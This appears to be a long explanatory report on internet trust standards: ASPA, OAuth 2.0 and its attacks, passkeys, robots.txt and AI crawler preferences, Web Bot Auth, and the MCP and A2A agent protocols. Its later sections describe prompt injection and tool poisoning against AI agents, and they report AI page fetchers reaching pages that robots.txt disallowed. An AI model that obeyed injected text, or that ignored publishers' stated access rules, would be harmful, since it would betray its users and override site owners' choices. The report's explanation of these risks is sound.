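In a newer method, Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), each network publishes a signed list of its providers, the larger networks it pays to carry its traffic. Other networks use these lists to spot paths that are implausible given those business relationships, but the lists don't prove the whole path.

Suppose a small company buys service from two carriers, North and South. Through a configuration error, it passes North's routes on to South, which may then send large amounts of traffic through the company's small connection. Engineers call this a route leak. RPKI doesn't detect it, because the routes still start at the right network, and BGPsec wouldn't either, because the path is genuine. But if North has published a list of its providers, the networks it uses to reach the rest of the internet, South can see that the company is not on it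 and reject the routes. Only North and South need to take part. The same check exposes an attacker who claims to be YouTube's provider, if YouTube has published a list. An attacker can still evade the check by inventing a longer path through networks that have no lists.

ASPA is not yet a standard. *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects* (Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues, 2026), which specifies the check, was still an Internet-Draft in August 2026. The working group had reached consensus on it but had missed its March target for sending it to the IESG. Networks have started publishing their lists anyway, as the regional registries have made this possible. Europe's registry did so in 2025, North America's by January 2026 and APNIC in July (APNIC, 2026). About 0.5% of networks had a list early in the year, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025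 year in review* (2026), and Hurricane Electric counted 2.54% in July. Publishing a list takes little effort, but as with RPKI, it will protect a network only where carriers reject the paths that fail the check.

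## Letting software act for a user: OAuth and passkeys

Signatures on emails, phone calls and routes show who or what sent something, but not what the sender may do. Suppose Ana wants a scheduling app, planner.example, to read the calendar she keeps with another company. In the mid-2000s, many apps would have asked for her calendar password. OAuth lets the calendar company give the app limited access without the password. The IETF published the core standard, OAuth 2.0, in October 2012, less than three months after its lead editor resigned in protest.

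*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with users giving their passwords to apps. The app has to store the password, usually in readable form, and gets far more access than it needs. The user can't cut off one app without changing the password, which cuts off all the others. A break-in at any of these apps exposes everything the password protects.

### How the app gets access without the password

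The app's developer first registers it with the calendar company and receives an identifier and usually a secret. Ana then clicks "Connect my calendar".

1. The app sends her browser to the calendar company's authorization server. The request contains the app's identifier, the access it wants, a return address and a random value tied to Ana's session.
2. The authorization server asks Ana to sign in and shows her what the app wants. She approves. Only the calendar company sees her password.
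3. The server sends her browser back to the return address with the random value and an authorization code, which works once and should expire within ten minutes. The app checks that the random value belongs to Ana's session.
4. The app sends the code directly to the authorization server, together with its secret.
5. The server checks that it issued the code to this app and that the return address matches. It then sends the app an access token, and often a refresh token for getting new access tokens later.
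6. The app includes the access token in each request to the calendar, which returns Ana's appointments.

A token is a string that represents Ana's permission. Its scope is what it allows, such as reading the calendar but not changing it. The code passes through Ana's browser, where other software might read it, but the token does not. Keeping the token out of the browser matters because most OAuth 2.0 tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them.

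### The flaw in the first version

A small group of web developers wrote OAuth 1.0 in 2007, outside any standards body, and announced a serious flaw in it in April 2009. CGISecurity's *OAuth Session Fixation Security Flaw Discovered* (2009) describes the attack. The attacker signs in to their own account at a legitimate app, starts connecting a calendar, saves the link to the approval page and persuades Ana to click it. She sees a genuine request from the app and approves it. The attacker then finishes the process, and the app shows Ana's appointments in the attacker's account.

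Twitter temporarily turned OAuth off and wrote that Yahoo and others had made similar decisions, according to Liquidmatrix Security Digest. The developers fixed the flaw in version 1.0a by adding a code that reaches the app only through the browser of the person who approved access. Software packages took longer to update, and Fedora, a version of Linux, issued the fix for its Perl software that October, as LWN's *perl-net-oauth* (2009) records. The random value in step 1 helps prevent the same trick in OAuth 2.0.

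### Why the lead editor resigned

OAuth 1.0 required the app to sign every request with a secret, so a stolen token was useless without the secret. Many developers found the signatures hard to get right. OAuth 2.0 dropped the requirement and relied on TLS to protect tokens from eavesdroppers. But the 2012 standard did not require TLS at the app's return address because deploying it was still, in the standard's words, "a significant hurdle for many client developers". Free automated certificates from Let's Encrypt did not become available until three years later.

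Eran Hammer edited both versions of OAuth. While he was at Yahoo and OAuth 2.0 was still a draft, he wrote that the OAuth community had made "a big mistake", according to CIO's *OAuth 2.0 security used by Facebook, others called weak*. He resigned in July 2012 with a blog post called "OAuth 2.0 and the Road to Hell". Sporny (2012) quotes the post's main security criticism, that the new tokens were "inherently less secure as specified", and its prediction of "major security failures in the next couple of years".

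Hammer also blamed a conflict between web companies, which wanted something simple, and enterprise vendors, which wanted OAuth to fit the identity systems they sell to large organizations. He wrote that the web developers had left as the work dragged on, until the group was "largely all enterprise… and me". In his view, the compromises had turned OAuth from a protocol into a loose framework, so two products could both follow the standard and still not work together.

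Hannes Tschofenig (2012), the working group's co-chair, replied on an IETF mailing list that the group had disagreed with Hammer about some design decisions, including one on security, and that it was "nothing uncommon" for an editor to step down over that. He also pointed out that anyone could take part. Zorn (2012) asked whether "corporate domination" of open standards was acceptable. In the thread that Bray (2012) joined, Dale Worley described a common problem at the IETF, in which companies that build a standard into their products dominate its development while the people who will use it are mostly absent. Tschofenig agreed that involving them would be good but saw no easy way to do it with such a large community. He thought most developers should use a ready-made library and never read the standard.

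Forrester's *Identity Protocol Gut Check* sided with the group. An IETF editor's job is to record consensus, and Hammer had no product that depended on the result, so he was free to argue for purer designs. Tim Bray, then at Google, found the enterprise requirements baffling but thought the core had survived them. He wrote on his blog that for a large and growing share of Google's services, "it's OAuth 2 or nothing" (Bray, 2012). A commenter named James Roper replied that Google could make any protocol succeed because outside programmers would fill any gaps, while small teams needed a standard that worked.

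Roper's objection is good, and it also explains much of OAuth's success. Google, Facebook and others controlled data that app developers wanted, and could make OAuth the only way to get it. Some supporters openly accepted the lack of interoperability. Hunt (2012), an Oracle participant, said "fuzzy interoperability" was the nature of the technology for now.

The evidence for vendor capture is weaker. Enterprise staff shaped the work, and Dick Hardt of Microsoft edited the final text. But Facebook, a web company, had adopted OAuth 2.0 long before it was finished, so enterprise vendors were not the only ones who wanted simpler tokens. Employees of Deutsche Telekom, IBM and Oracle also wrote the group's analysis of possible attacks, *OAuth 2.0 Threat Model and Security Considerations* (Lodderstedt, McGloin and Hunt, 2011). OAuth 2.0's tokens were weaker than Hammer wanted, but users no longer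 had to give their passwords to every app.

### An attack that took years to close

The first well-known attacks came within a year of Hammer's resignation. The researcher Egor Homakov combined weaknesses in Facebook's use of OAuth with a bug in Chrome to obtain login credentials for apps that a user had authorized. Dark Reading's *The Road To Hell Is Authenticated By Facebook* predicted many more attacks of this kind.

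In 2016, Daniel Fett, Ralf Küsters and Guido Schmitz of the University of Trier published a formal analysis of OAuth 2.0. They built a mathematical model of browsers, servers and attackers, tried to prove the protocol secure, and found four attacks. After they added fixes, the proof succeeded. The TLS working group was getting the same kind of help with TLS 1.3 at the time, but TLS 1.3 was still a draft that the group could edit, while OAuth 2.0 had been in use for years.

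One of the four is the mix-up attack, which affects apps that connect to several companies' authorization servers. Suppose the scheduling app supports many calendar services, and a criminal runs one of them, crook.example.

1. The criminal tricks Ana into choosing crook.example. The app records her choice and sends her browser there.
2. The criminal's server immediately forwards her browser to the approval page of her real calendar company. The page is genuine, and Ana approves the app.
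3. The real company returns an authorization code to the app.
4. The app still believes it is dealing with crook.example, so it sends the code there.

The criminal now has a valid code for Ana's calendar. If the app has no secret, as is common for phone apps, the criminal may be able to exchange the code for a token. Otherwise, the criminal can try to insert the code into their own session with the app, which would connect Ana's calendar to the criminal's account.

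To prevent this, the authorization server puts its own name next to the code in step 3. The app then detects that the code did not come from crook.example and stops. The IETF standardized this label in 2022 and added the defense to its general security advice in January 2025. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), published as RFC 9700 with Fett as a co-author, requires every app that uses more than one authorization server to prevent mix-ups. It also bans unencrypted return addresses for web apps and a mode in which the app still collects the user's password.

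RFC 9700 appeared more than twelve years after the core standard, and publishing it doesn't update existing software. It was also soon incomplete, because researchers discovered more threats, which Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues (2025) covered in a draft posted by December 2025. OAuth 2.1, which would replace the 2012 standard, was still an Internet-Draft in its October 2026 version (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026).

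### The theft of Drift's tokens

Attackers can also steal tokens from the apps that hold them, without attacking the OAuth exchange. Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, is one that businesses connect to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. In August 2025 an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys that might open further systems. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from August 8 to at least August 18. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on August 20.

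A Google analyst told Cybersecurity Dive that the company knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. The attacker did not need a flaw in Salesforce's own software. Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) explains that the requests carried valid tokens, so the attacker did not need anyone's password or a second login step.

A similar breach happened in June 2026 through Klue, a business intelligence service. An intruder got in with an old credential, took customers' tokens and used them to copy Salesforce data. Poireault (2026) reports that at least five of the affected customers were cybersecurity companies. Even expert buyers had therefore trusted a supplier with access they could not fully protect.

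These cases support Hammer's complaint about bearer tokens, though signatures might not have prevented either one. An intruder who can copy an app's tokens may also be able to copy its secret keys, unless the app keeps the keys in separate hardware. Narrower scopes and shorter-lived permissions would have limited the damage in both cases. Richer, Mills and Tschofenig (2013) proposed tokens that work only with a secret key, but that draft never became a standard. The IETF published other ways of doing this in 2020 and 2023, and RFC 9700 recommends them.

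### Passkeys and phishing

OAuth does not specify how Ana signs in at step 2. If she uses a password, a criminal can steal it with a fake copy of the sign-in page. Passkeys remove this danger. They rely on Web Authentication (WebAuthn), which the W3C made a Recommendation in 2019 and developed with the FIDO Alliance, an industry group working to replace passwords.

When Ana creates a passkey for bank.example, her phone generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one, and gives the bank the public one. At each sign-in, the bank sends a random number, and Ana unlocks the phone with her fingerprint or PIN. The phone signs the number together with the domain her browser is visiting, and the bank checks the signature. If she is on bank-login.example, the phone finds no passkey for that domain and signs nothing, even if Ana doesn't notice the wrong address. She also has no secret to type into the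 wrong page, and someone who steals the bank's database gets only public keys.

The standard alone did not bring in many ordinary users. Early versions often tied the key to a single device, so losing the device could mean losing the account. In May 2022, Apple, Google and Microsoft jointly backed passkeys (Biometric Update, *State of passkeys 2025*). They built passkeys into their phones, computers and browsers, and users could now copy them between devices through an Apple or Google account. The FIDO Alliance estimated that about 3 billion passkeys were in use in October 2025 (Expert Insights, 2025) and 5 billion by May 2026 (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

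One person may have dozens of passkeys, so these totals are a poor measure of how many people use them. The alliance surveyed 11,000 adults in ten countries who regularly log in to online services, and 75% had enabled at least one passkey (*The State of Passkeys 2026*). The alliance exists to promote passkeys, but they probably did reach most regular internet users within about seven years of the standard, and most of that growth followed the three companies' decision. Their effect on account theft is less clear, because many sites still accept a password instead, and a criminal can trick the user into revealing it.

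Critics complain that passkeys tie users to the same three companies. A person can write down a password and type it into any device, but needs software to move a passkey. For the first few years, someone who switched from an iPhone to an Android phone often had to create new passkeys site by site, and losing an Apple or Google account could mean losing the passkeys stored in it. Independent password managers can also hold passkeys, and the FIDO Alliance has developed a format for transferring them, which Apple began supporting in 2025. The complaint is weaker now, but the companies put passkeys into wide use years before they made them easy to move.

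### What AI agents change

A passkey normally needs a person to unlock it, so an AI agent working alone can't sign in with one. The agent needs delegated access, and MCP already uses OAuth for this. But OAuth 2.0 was designed for apps like Ana's scheduler, and agents differ from them in ways that weaken its protections.

The authorization-code flow requires someone at a browser to read the request and decide whether to approve it. An agent booking a trip for Ana overnight may find that it needs a receipt from her email. The agent can wait until she wakes up, or she can grant it access in advance, before anyone knows whether it will need that access. Frequent requests don't solve the problem, because people who see too many tend to approve them without reading. OAuth also has a mode for programs that act on their own behalf, but it never asks for Ana's approval.

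Ana's approval also covers a particular registered program. She can expect the scheduler to do roughly the same thing every day, since its developer wrote the code that uses the token. An agent is much less predictable. After a prompt injection, it still has the same identifier, secret and valid token, so the calendar company can't tell from these that someone else is now giving the instructions. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, Ana may not know which program is using her permission.

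Scopes are often too broad for such tasks. In OAuth 2.0, a scope is a list of short labels that the service defines in advance, such as one for reading mail and another for sending it. Ana may want to allow her agent to read only messages about this trip, reply only to the hotel and spend no more than €400. In 2023, the IETF published a more detailed permission format that could express the spending limit, but the payment service would have to support and enforce it. With any format, someone still has to decide which messages are about the trip. If the agent decides, a stranger's email can influence the decision.

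## Telling AI crawlers what they may take: robots.txt, AI Preferences and Web Bot Auth

Web publishers have long used a text file called robots.txt to ask bots to stay away from some or all of their pages. Like Do Not Track, it states a preference that the recipient can ignore, but search engines mostly obeyed it. Companies that build AI models now collect pages for training, and their assistants fetch more pages to answer questions. In response, the IETF's AI Preferences working group is writing a vocabulary for what a company may do with a site's pages, and its Web Bot Auth working group is designing a way for a bot to prove who runs it. As of November 2026, neither group had finished a standard.

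### How a crawler reads robots.txt

A crawler is a program that downloads pages by following links. In 1994, when badly written crawlers were overloading small web servers, the programmer Martijn Koster proposed that every site put its rules for them in one file at a fixed address. Suppose news.example publishes this one:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, should follow the group of rules addressed to it and not crawl the site. Any crawler that the file does not name follows the second group and does not crawl the drafts folder. If two rules in a group match the same page, the one with the longer path applies.

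These rules govern access, so a site can allow a company to index a page and refuse training on it only if the company uses a different name for each purpose. Google, for example, lets sites refuse AI training by addressing rules to "Google-Extended" without blocking its search crawler.

Search engines had good reasons to obey robots.txt. Few sites shut them out, because most wanted to appear in search results, and a site could block the internet address of a crawler that ignored the file. The IETF standardized robots.txt as RFC 9309 in September 2022, 28 years after Koster's proposal and two months before ChatGPT appeared. AI training weakened the exchange of access for traffic, because a developer can train a model on an article without sending its publisher any readers.

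### What AI crawlers and assistants do with it

Zyte, which sells web scraping services, found in *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) that 12.7% of top landing pages blocked AI crawlers by name and another 27.2% blocked all bots. Only 8.4% named GPTBot. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news media standards body IPTC, reports that 38.1% of sites blocked GPTBot, though blanket blocks may be counted differently in the two reports.

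Individual creators have more trouble using the file. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), which included a survey of 203 artists, found strong demand for such tools, but many did not know about robots.txt or could not edit it through their hosting services. Some crawlers also ignored the file. Blocking by a network company such as Cloudflare worked better, but few sites used it at the time.

The worst compliance figures are for page fetchers, which load a single page when someone asks an AI assistant a question. PPC Land (2026) reports data for the first half of 2026 from TollBit, a company that monitors bots and sells content licensing. On European sites, about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached pages that the site had disallowed. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the sites whose robots.txt files named them. TollBit benefits from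 publishers' alarm, and it counts every request to a disallowed page as a bypass, whether or not the operator has promised to follow robots.txt. Still, the finding about ChatGPT-User is believable, because OpenAI warns in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to it.

In December 2025, OpenAI removed its promise that its ChatGPT-User fetcher would obey robots.txt. It argues that a person asked for the page, and Perplexity and Google take the same view of their own fetchers. Anthropic says all three of its bots obey robots.txt. OpenAI's argument has some force, since a browser does not read robots.txt when someone types in an address. But when someone asks a general question, the assistant chooses the pages, and the person may read its answer without visiting any of them. For the publisher, the assistant is then closer to a search engine that sends no visitors.

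Publishers that block AI crawlers may also lose traffic. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked them lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

### The proposed vocabulary

The AI Preferences group wants to let sites state preferences about the use of their content instead of access to it. The September version of its main draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defines three categories.

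| Label | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| train-ai | Changing the learned parameters of a generative AI model | Models used only for other tasks, such as ranking |
| ai-use | Giving the page to a generative model as input | Pages the user provides directly |
| search | Selecting pages and directing users to them, with a link and excerpts | Generated summaries |

A site can allow or disallow each category of use. Suppose news.example publishes "train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y". A search engine may list an article with its title, an excerpt and a link. It may also train a model on the article if it uses that model only to produce such results, because the search preference overrides the other two. It should not train a chatbot on the article or feed it to a model that writes summaries. If two statements conflict, the stricter one applies, but a license agreement can override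 both. If a site states no preference for a category, its preference counts as unknown and each company chooses its own default.

The group neither enforces these preferences nor checks whether anyone follows them. The charter in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* rules out technical enforcement, authentication of crawlers and auditing of AI training. Keller and Thomson write that their draft does not "ensure that preferences are followed". A publisher that suspects a company of ignoring its preference usually cannot inspect the training data.

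### Two missed deadlines

The IETF approved the charter on January 7, 2025, with the group's two main documents due by the end of August. Open Future (2026), a European think tank that took part, says the group seemed close to consensus after a design meeting in London. But the group had rushed its discussion of AI use, the two main positions on it proved irreconcilable, and the last call on the text failed. According to the chairs' slides for a meeting in Zurich that autumn, published by the IETF, many newcomers had joined and the depth of the disagreement had only then become apparent.

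In September 2025, the AI Preferences group's deadlines moved to August 2026. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026) describes how the group tried at Zurich to define its categories by what an AI system produces instead of what goes into it. By November, an IETF meeting summary described the group as "back to square one". Participants removed many of the disputed terms, and in the March minutes (IETF, 2026), co-chair Mark Nottingham said the group made progress at meetings but little between them. The September draft again defines AI use by what goes into the model.

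Publishers want a category for AI use because a chatbot's answer can replace a visit to their site, even if the AI company never trained on the article. At a March meeting, recorded in the IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2026), participants pressed for coverage of summaries. The exemption for pages that users provide is especially contentious. The preference clearly does not apply if a user pastes an article into a chatbot, but the group has not decided whether it applies if the user pastes only the address. In October, one participant asked on the IETF mailing list why the group was protecting "non-consensual" AI use on behalf of users.

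Others think the group is already giving site owners too much power. The EFF argued in June 2026 that preference signals could become legally binding in some countries and give websites a veto over research, archiving and tools for people with disabilities. digitalmedusa, in *Missing Notes on AI Training Standards and Policy*, complains that the group overlooks end users and small open-source developers. Unlike a large AI company, a volunteer project usually can't buy a license when a site refuses.

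The group missed its August 2026 deadlines too. The September draft includes a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus, and in November Nottingham was polling participants about a February 2027 meeting. The IETF's record shows no charter changes up to July 2026. DMARC and DNSSEC took longer than the almost two years this group has spent, but AI companies changed their products several times while the group argued over definitions.

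### The four companies' opt-out

On October 30, 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic posted *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, an Internet-Draft that the working group had not yet considered. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced they would support it. Under the draft, a site would add an ordinary group to robots.txt that names a purpose, AI training, instead of a crawler. Many existing crawlers could read it without new parsing software, and site owners would no longer have to keep up with a growing list of crawler names.

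When specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* listed companies' plans for the shared AI training opt-out, no company had announced a working version. Anthropic had started implementing it, OpenAI aimed for the coming months, Google for early 2027 and Microsoft for February 1, 2027. A rule addressed to every crawler will not count as a training opt-out, and Google will ignore the new group on sites that already have rules for Google-Extended. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Google's version will also cover grounding, in which Gemini models use web pages to support an answer. Microsoft will stop honoring its older opt-out on March 1, so sites that rely on it will have to switch.

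Alissa Cooper, a former IETF chair, points out in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) that four companies of this size could make the draft the usual method whatever the IETF decides. She also notes that the draft gives publishers no way to allow search while refusing training, although Google and Microsoft run nearly all web search. The companies borrowed the working group's definition of training, which was close to settled, and left the harder question of AI answers to the group. The draft will make opting out more convenient for publishers, but most could already refuse training at these companies individually.

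### What courts and European rules add

European law gives these signals some legal weight. EU copyright law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved that right, and for online works the reservation should be machine-readable. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting such reservations. Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice accompanying the Act promise to follow robots.txt and other machine-readable preferences. The Internet Society's *AI Preferences (aipref)* (2026) says the EU is putting a lot of pressure on AI companies to adopt the code, though Meta refused to sign it in 2025.

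Courts have so far given more weight to how a rights holder expresses an objection to copying than to the objection itself. In December 2025, a Hamburg appeals court ruled against a photographer who relied on a photo agency's written terms, because nobody had shown that software could interpret them in 2021, when the copying took place. The same month, in the publisher Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI, a US federal judge ruled that robots.txt does not count as an access control under the US law against breaking digital locks. That ruling did not decide whether the training itself infringed copyright.

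An agreed vocabulary would therefore help most in Europe, where it could show exactly which uses an owner had reserved. California's experience with Global Privacy Control suggests that such a signal can change what companies do. Compliance would be harder to check for AI training, though, because a regulator can test a website's opt-out from outside but needs the company's cooperation to check a training set.

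### How a bot signs a request

A site that wants to treat bots differently first has to know which bot is visiting. Most bots state a name in each request, but anyone can copy the name. Sites can also keep lists of each operator's internet addresses, which change and may be shared. Web Bot Auth replaces these with a signature, as DKIM did for email:

1. The operator of a price-comparison bot, shopbot.example, generates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its domain.
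2. The bot adds a header to each request that says where to find the key. It signs selected parts of the request, including the name of the site it is visiting, along with an expiry time.
3. The site, or a network company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the site knows that the request came from someone with shopbot.example's private key. It then decides whether to let the bot in.

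Because the signature covers the name of the site being visited, a stolen signature cannot be used at another site. According to natielimelech-en.pages.dev's *web-bot-auth*, Cloudflare recommends that signatures expire after about a minute, which limits reuse at the same site.

The IETF held a birds-of-a-feather (BoF) meeting on Web Bot Auth in July 2025 and then chartered a working group, whose technical documents were due in April 2026. The main protocol, the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), was still a draft in September 2026, but Cloudflare already checks these signatures, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since 2025. Employees of Cloudflare and Google wrote an earlier version of the draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026).

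### Who decides which bots may browse

The group's meeting in Montreal in November 2025 nearly became a second debate over whether the group should exist. According to the minutes (IETF, 2025), Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a Consumer Reports bot that checks what prices a shop shows to anonymous visitors. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can block it or show it different prices. Gillmor feared that the main result would be preferential access for well-resourced companies. Cooper doubted that you can tell much about a bot's behavior from its identity. David Schinazi, one of the chairs, conceded that they had perhaps "jumped the gun".

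Critics worry most about network companies. A signature doesn't show whether a bot is trustworthy, and IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* puts tracking the reputation of bots outside the group's scope. Few site owners will research thousands of operators, so many will rely on someone else's list. Cloudflare helps write the protocol, checks the signatures, decides which bots count as "verified" and sells ways to charge bots for access. More than 20% of web domains use its network, and the company describes losing trusted status there as "a deterrent with teeth". The *DRAFT Charter* warned against new "choke points", but the approved charter calls only for care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks".

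Cloudflare's defaults show how much such a company can do without a standard. From September 15, 2026, its default settings for new domains block training crawlers and AI agents on pages with advertisements. By default, a customer who blocks training also blocks Googlebot, because Google uses that crawler for both search and training. Cloudflare wants companies like Google to run a separate crawler for each purpose. Customers can change these defaults, and publishers get a way to refuse crawlers that the crawlers cannot simply ignore.

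Signatures could help small operators, who would need only a domain and a key to prove that their bots are not impostors. This benefit disappears if sites start rejecting every bot that isn't on a large company's list. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF in July, proposes letting bots authenticate without revealing who runs them. That would suit the Consumer Reports bot, but a shop that wants to keep price checkers out would have little reason to accept it.

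## Protocols for AI agents: company projects first, standards bodies second

A hotel's website could use Web Bot Auth to check whose agent is visiting, but the agent would still need a way to ask for a room, and the hotel's software a way to answer. The best-known protocols for this came from AI companies. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) carries messages between agents. Both were already in wide use when IETF participants began discussing what, if anything, a standards body should add.

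### How an agent books a trip

Suppose Ana asks her agent to book a flight and a hotel for a conference in Lisbon.

1. The agent's software connects through MCP to her calendar company and an airline. Each runs an MCP server, which returns a list of its tools. One of the airline's tools might be called search_flights, with a description in plain English and a list of the inputs it needs.
2. The software gives these descriptions to the AI model together with Ana's request. The model responds with the name of a tool and the inputs, such as the city and the dates.
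3. The software sends this call to the airline's server, which runs the search. The results go back to the model, which picks the next step.
4. The hotel has an agent of its own. Ana's agent fetches its "agent card", a file that lists what the hotel's agent can do and how to sign in.
5. Ana's agent sends its request in an A2A message. The hotel's agent opens a numbered task and can report that it is working, needs more information or has finished.
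6. Ana approves the price, and the hotel's agent returns a confirmation.

The airline's tool performs one defined operation. The hotel's agent chooses how to do its job, and Ana's agent sees only the messages and the result.

Ana's model reads tool descriptions, search results and the hotel's messages as text, so any of them can carry a prompt injection. Researchers call it tool poisoning when a malicious server hides instructions in a tool's description. Many programs never show these descriptions to the user.

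### From company release to foundation

| Date | Company protocols | Standards bodies |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic releases MCP | |
| March 2025 | MCP adds rules for authorization | |
| April 2025 | Google releases A2A | |
| June 2025 | A2A moves to the Linux Foundation; MCP revises its authorization rules | |
| November 2025 | | IETF side meeting on agents in Montreal |
| December 2025 | MCP moves to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation | |
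| July 2026 | MCP drops its built-in sessions | IETF sessions on agentproto and DAWN in Vienna |
| October 2026 | | IETF charters DAWN |
| November 2026 | | IETF session on AUDIT in San Francisco |

MCP's first users mostly ran servers on their own computers, and the first version had no standard way for a remote server to check what a client was allowed to do. The March 2025 revision added one based on OAuth. It was designed for each MCP server to issue its own access tokens, which was awkward for companies that already had a system for this. The June revision separated issuing tokens from checking them. It also required clients to state which server a token was for, so that a malicious server could not use the token elsewhere. Authorization remained optional, and by then developers had published thousands of servers.

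A neutral foundation makes it easier for competitors to adopt a protocol, because no single company owns it. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation. But MCP's maintainers still decide what goes into the protocol, and they can reorganize the work faster than the IETF could. MCP has its own working groups, and *I Mapped Every MCP Working Group, Interest Group, And Extension* (Lane, 2026) reports that the one for agents became an interest group on October 16.

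### What researchers found in MCP servers

In mid-2025, the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers exposed on the internet. It checked 119 by hand, and all of them listed their tools without requiring authentication, though using some of the tools may have required it. Later that year, Astrix, another security company, examined more than 5,200 open-source servers and found that 53% relied on long-lived keys or similar fixed secrets. Only 8.5% used OAuth, although MCP's authorization rules had been out for months.

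In 2025, researchers at Queen's University in Canada scanned 1,899 open-source servers and found ordinary software vulnerabilities in 7.2% and signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%. In January 2026, the company BlueRock reported that 36.7% of more than 7,000 servers might let an attacker make the server fetch data from machines inside its owner's network. The two studies used different samples and tests, so the higher figure does not show that servers got worse. Most companies that publish such figures sell security products, and the samples probably include many abandoned hobby projects.

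Popular software had flaws too. In July 2025, the company JFrog described one in mcp-remote, a connector with more than 437,000 downloads, that let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer. Six months later, the company Cyata disclosed three flaws in a server that Anthropic had published as a reference for other developers. An attacker could exploit them by getting the AI model to read malicious text.

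Better code would fix most of these flaws, and a standards body can't write that code for developers. The exception is authorization, which MCP's designers left out of the first version and many developers did not add later.

### The IETF looks for a role

In November 2025, Jonathan Rosenberg and another engineer held a side meeting on AI agents at the IETF's meeting in Montreal. Side meetings have no official standing, but about 125 people came and roughly as many joined online, according to the IETF post *Agentic AI communications* (2026). In that post, Rosenberg's co-organizer saw little need to standardize how people talk to their own agents, but argued that agents from different organizations would need common rules for finding each other, sharing context and limiting what each may do.

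In January 2026, Raggett told a W3C mailing list about a proposed IETF group that would produce its own protocol for agents working together, probably starting from A2A. In March, the IETF held a session in Shenzhen to compare the many agent proposals. The session was not meant to form a group, according to the Internet Society's guide, *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*. By June the focus had moved to a layer underneath the existing protocols. In *Agent Communication Protocols*, Krishnan (2026) asked for a BoF on a group called agentproto, which would write a protocol for long-lived sessions between agents, or between agents and tools, and a framework showing how to combine that protocol with other standards.

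The BoF took place in Vienna on July 23. The organizers expected 200 people, and the IETF's attendance list has 368. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) give the proponents' main example, in which a user tells an agent to "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". The cancellation has to reach every agent working on the hotel booking, even one in the middle of a large download, without affecting the flight. Ordinary web requests do not track which jobs belong together, so the proponents wanted a session protocol that would, and that both MCP and A2A could use.

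The chairs ended with a show of hands on eight questions.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
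| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

A show of hands does not bind the IETF. The answers on scope and on forming a group also seem contradictory, since the charter contained the scope that most people had just rejected. Many participants probably wanted a group and expected to fix its charter later. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the presenters, warned against taking the question "is it correct" to mean "is it complete".

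The last two rows are more worrying for the proposal, because more than three times as many people offered to write or review documents as to build the protocols. Forty-two implementers would be plenty if they included the teams behind the most widely used agents, but we can't tell from the count whether they did.

### Why participants rejected the scope

Some participants doubted that agents needed a new protocol. Richard Barnes thought the problem looked like one for applications to solve, and noted that basic protocols such as DNS and HTTP have no way to pause and resume a job. Mark Nottingham asked why the protocol should manage this instead of the programs at each end. Parisa Foroughi pointed out that A2A already has an identifier that agents working toward the same goal can share.

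MCP was also moving away from sessions. Maxwell Gerber told the meeting that its next revision, which came out later that month, would remove them. A server that keeps a session has to store information about each client between requests, which makes it harder to spread the work over many machines. Rosenberg took MCP's difficulty with sessions as evidence that a better session protocol was needed. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild their systems on an IETF protocol. The proponents could not name a committed adopter, although one of them, Dapeng Liu of Alibaba, reported that someone from the MCP project had proposed a change to the charter.

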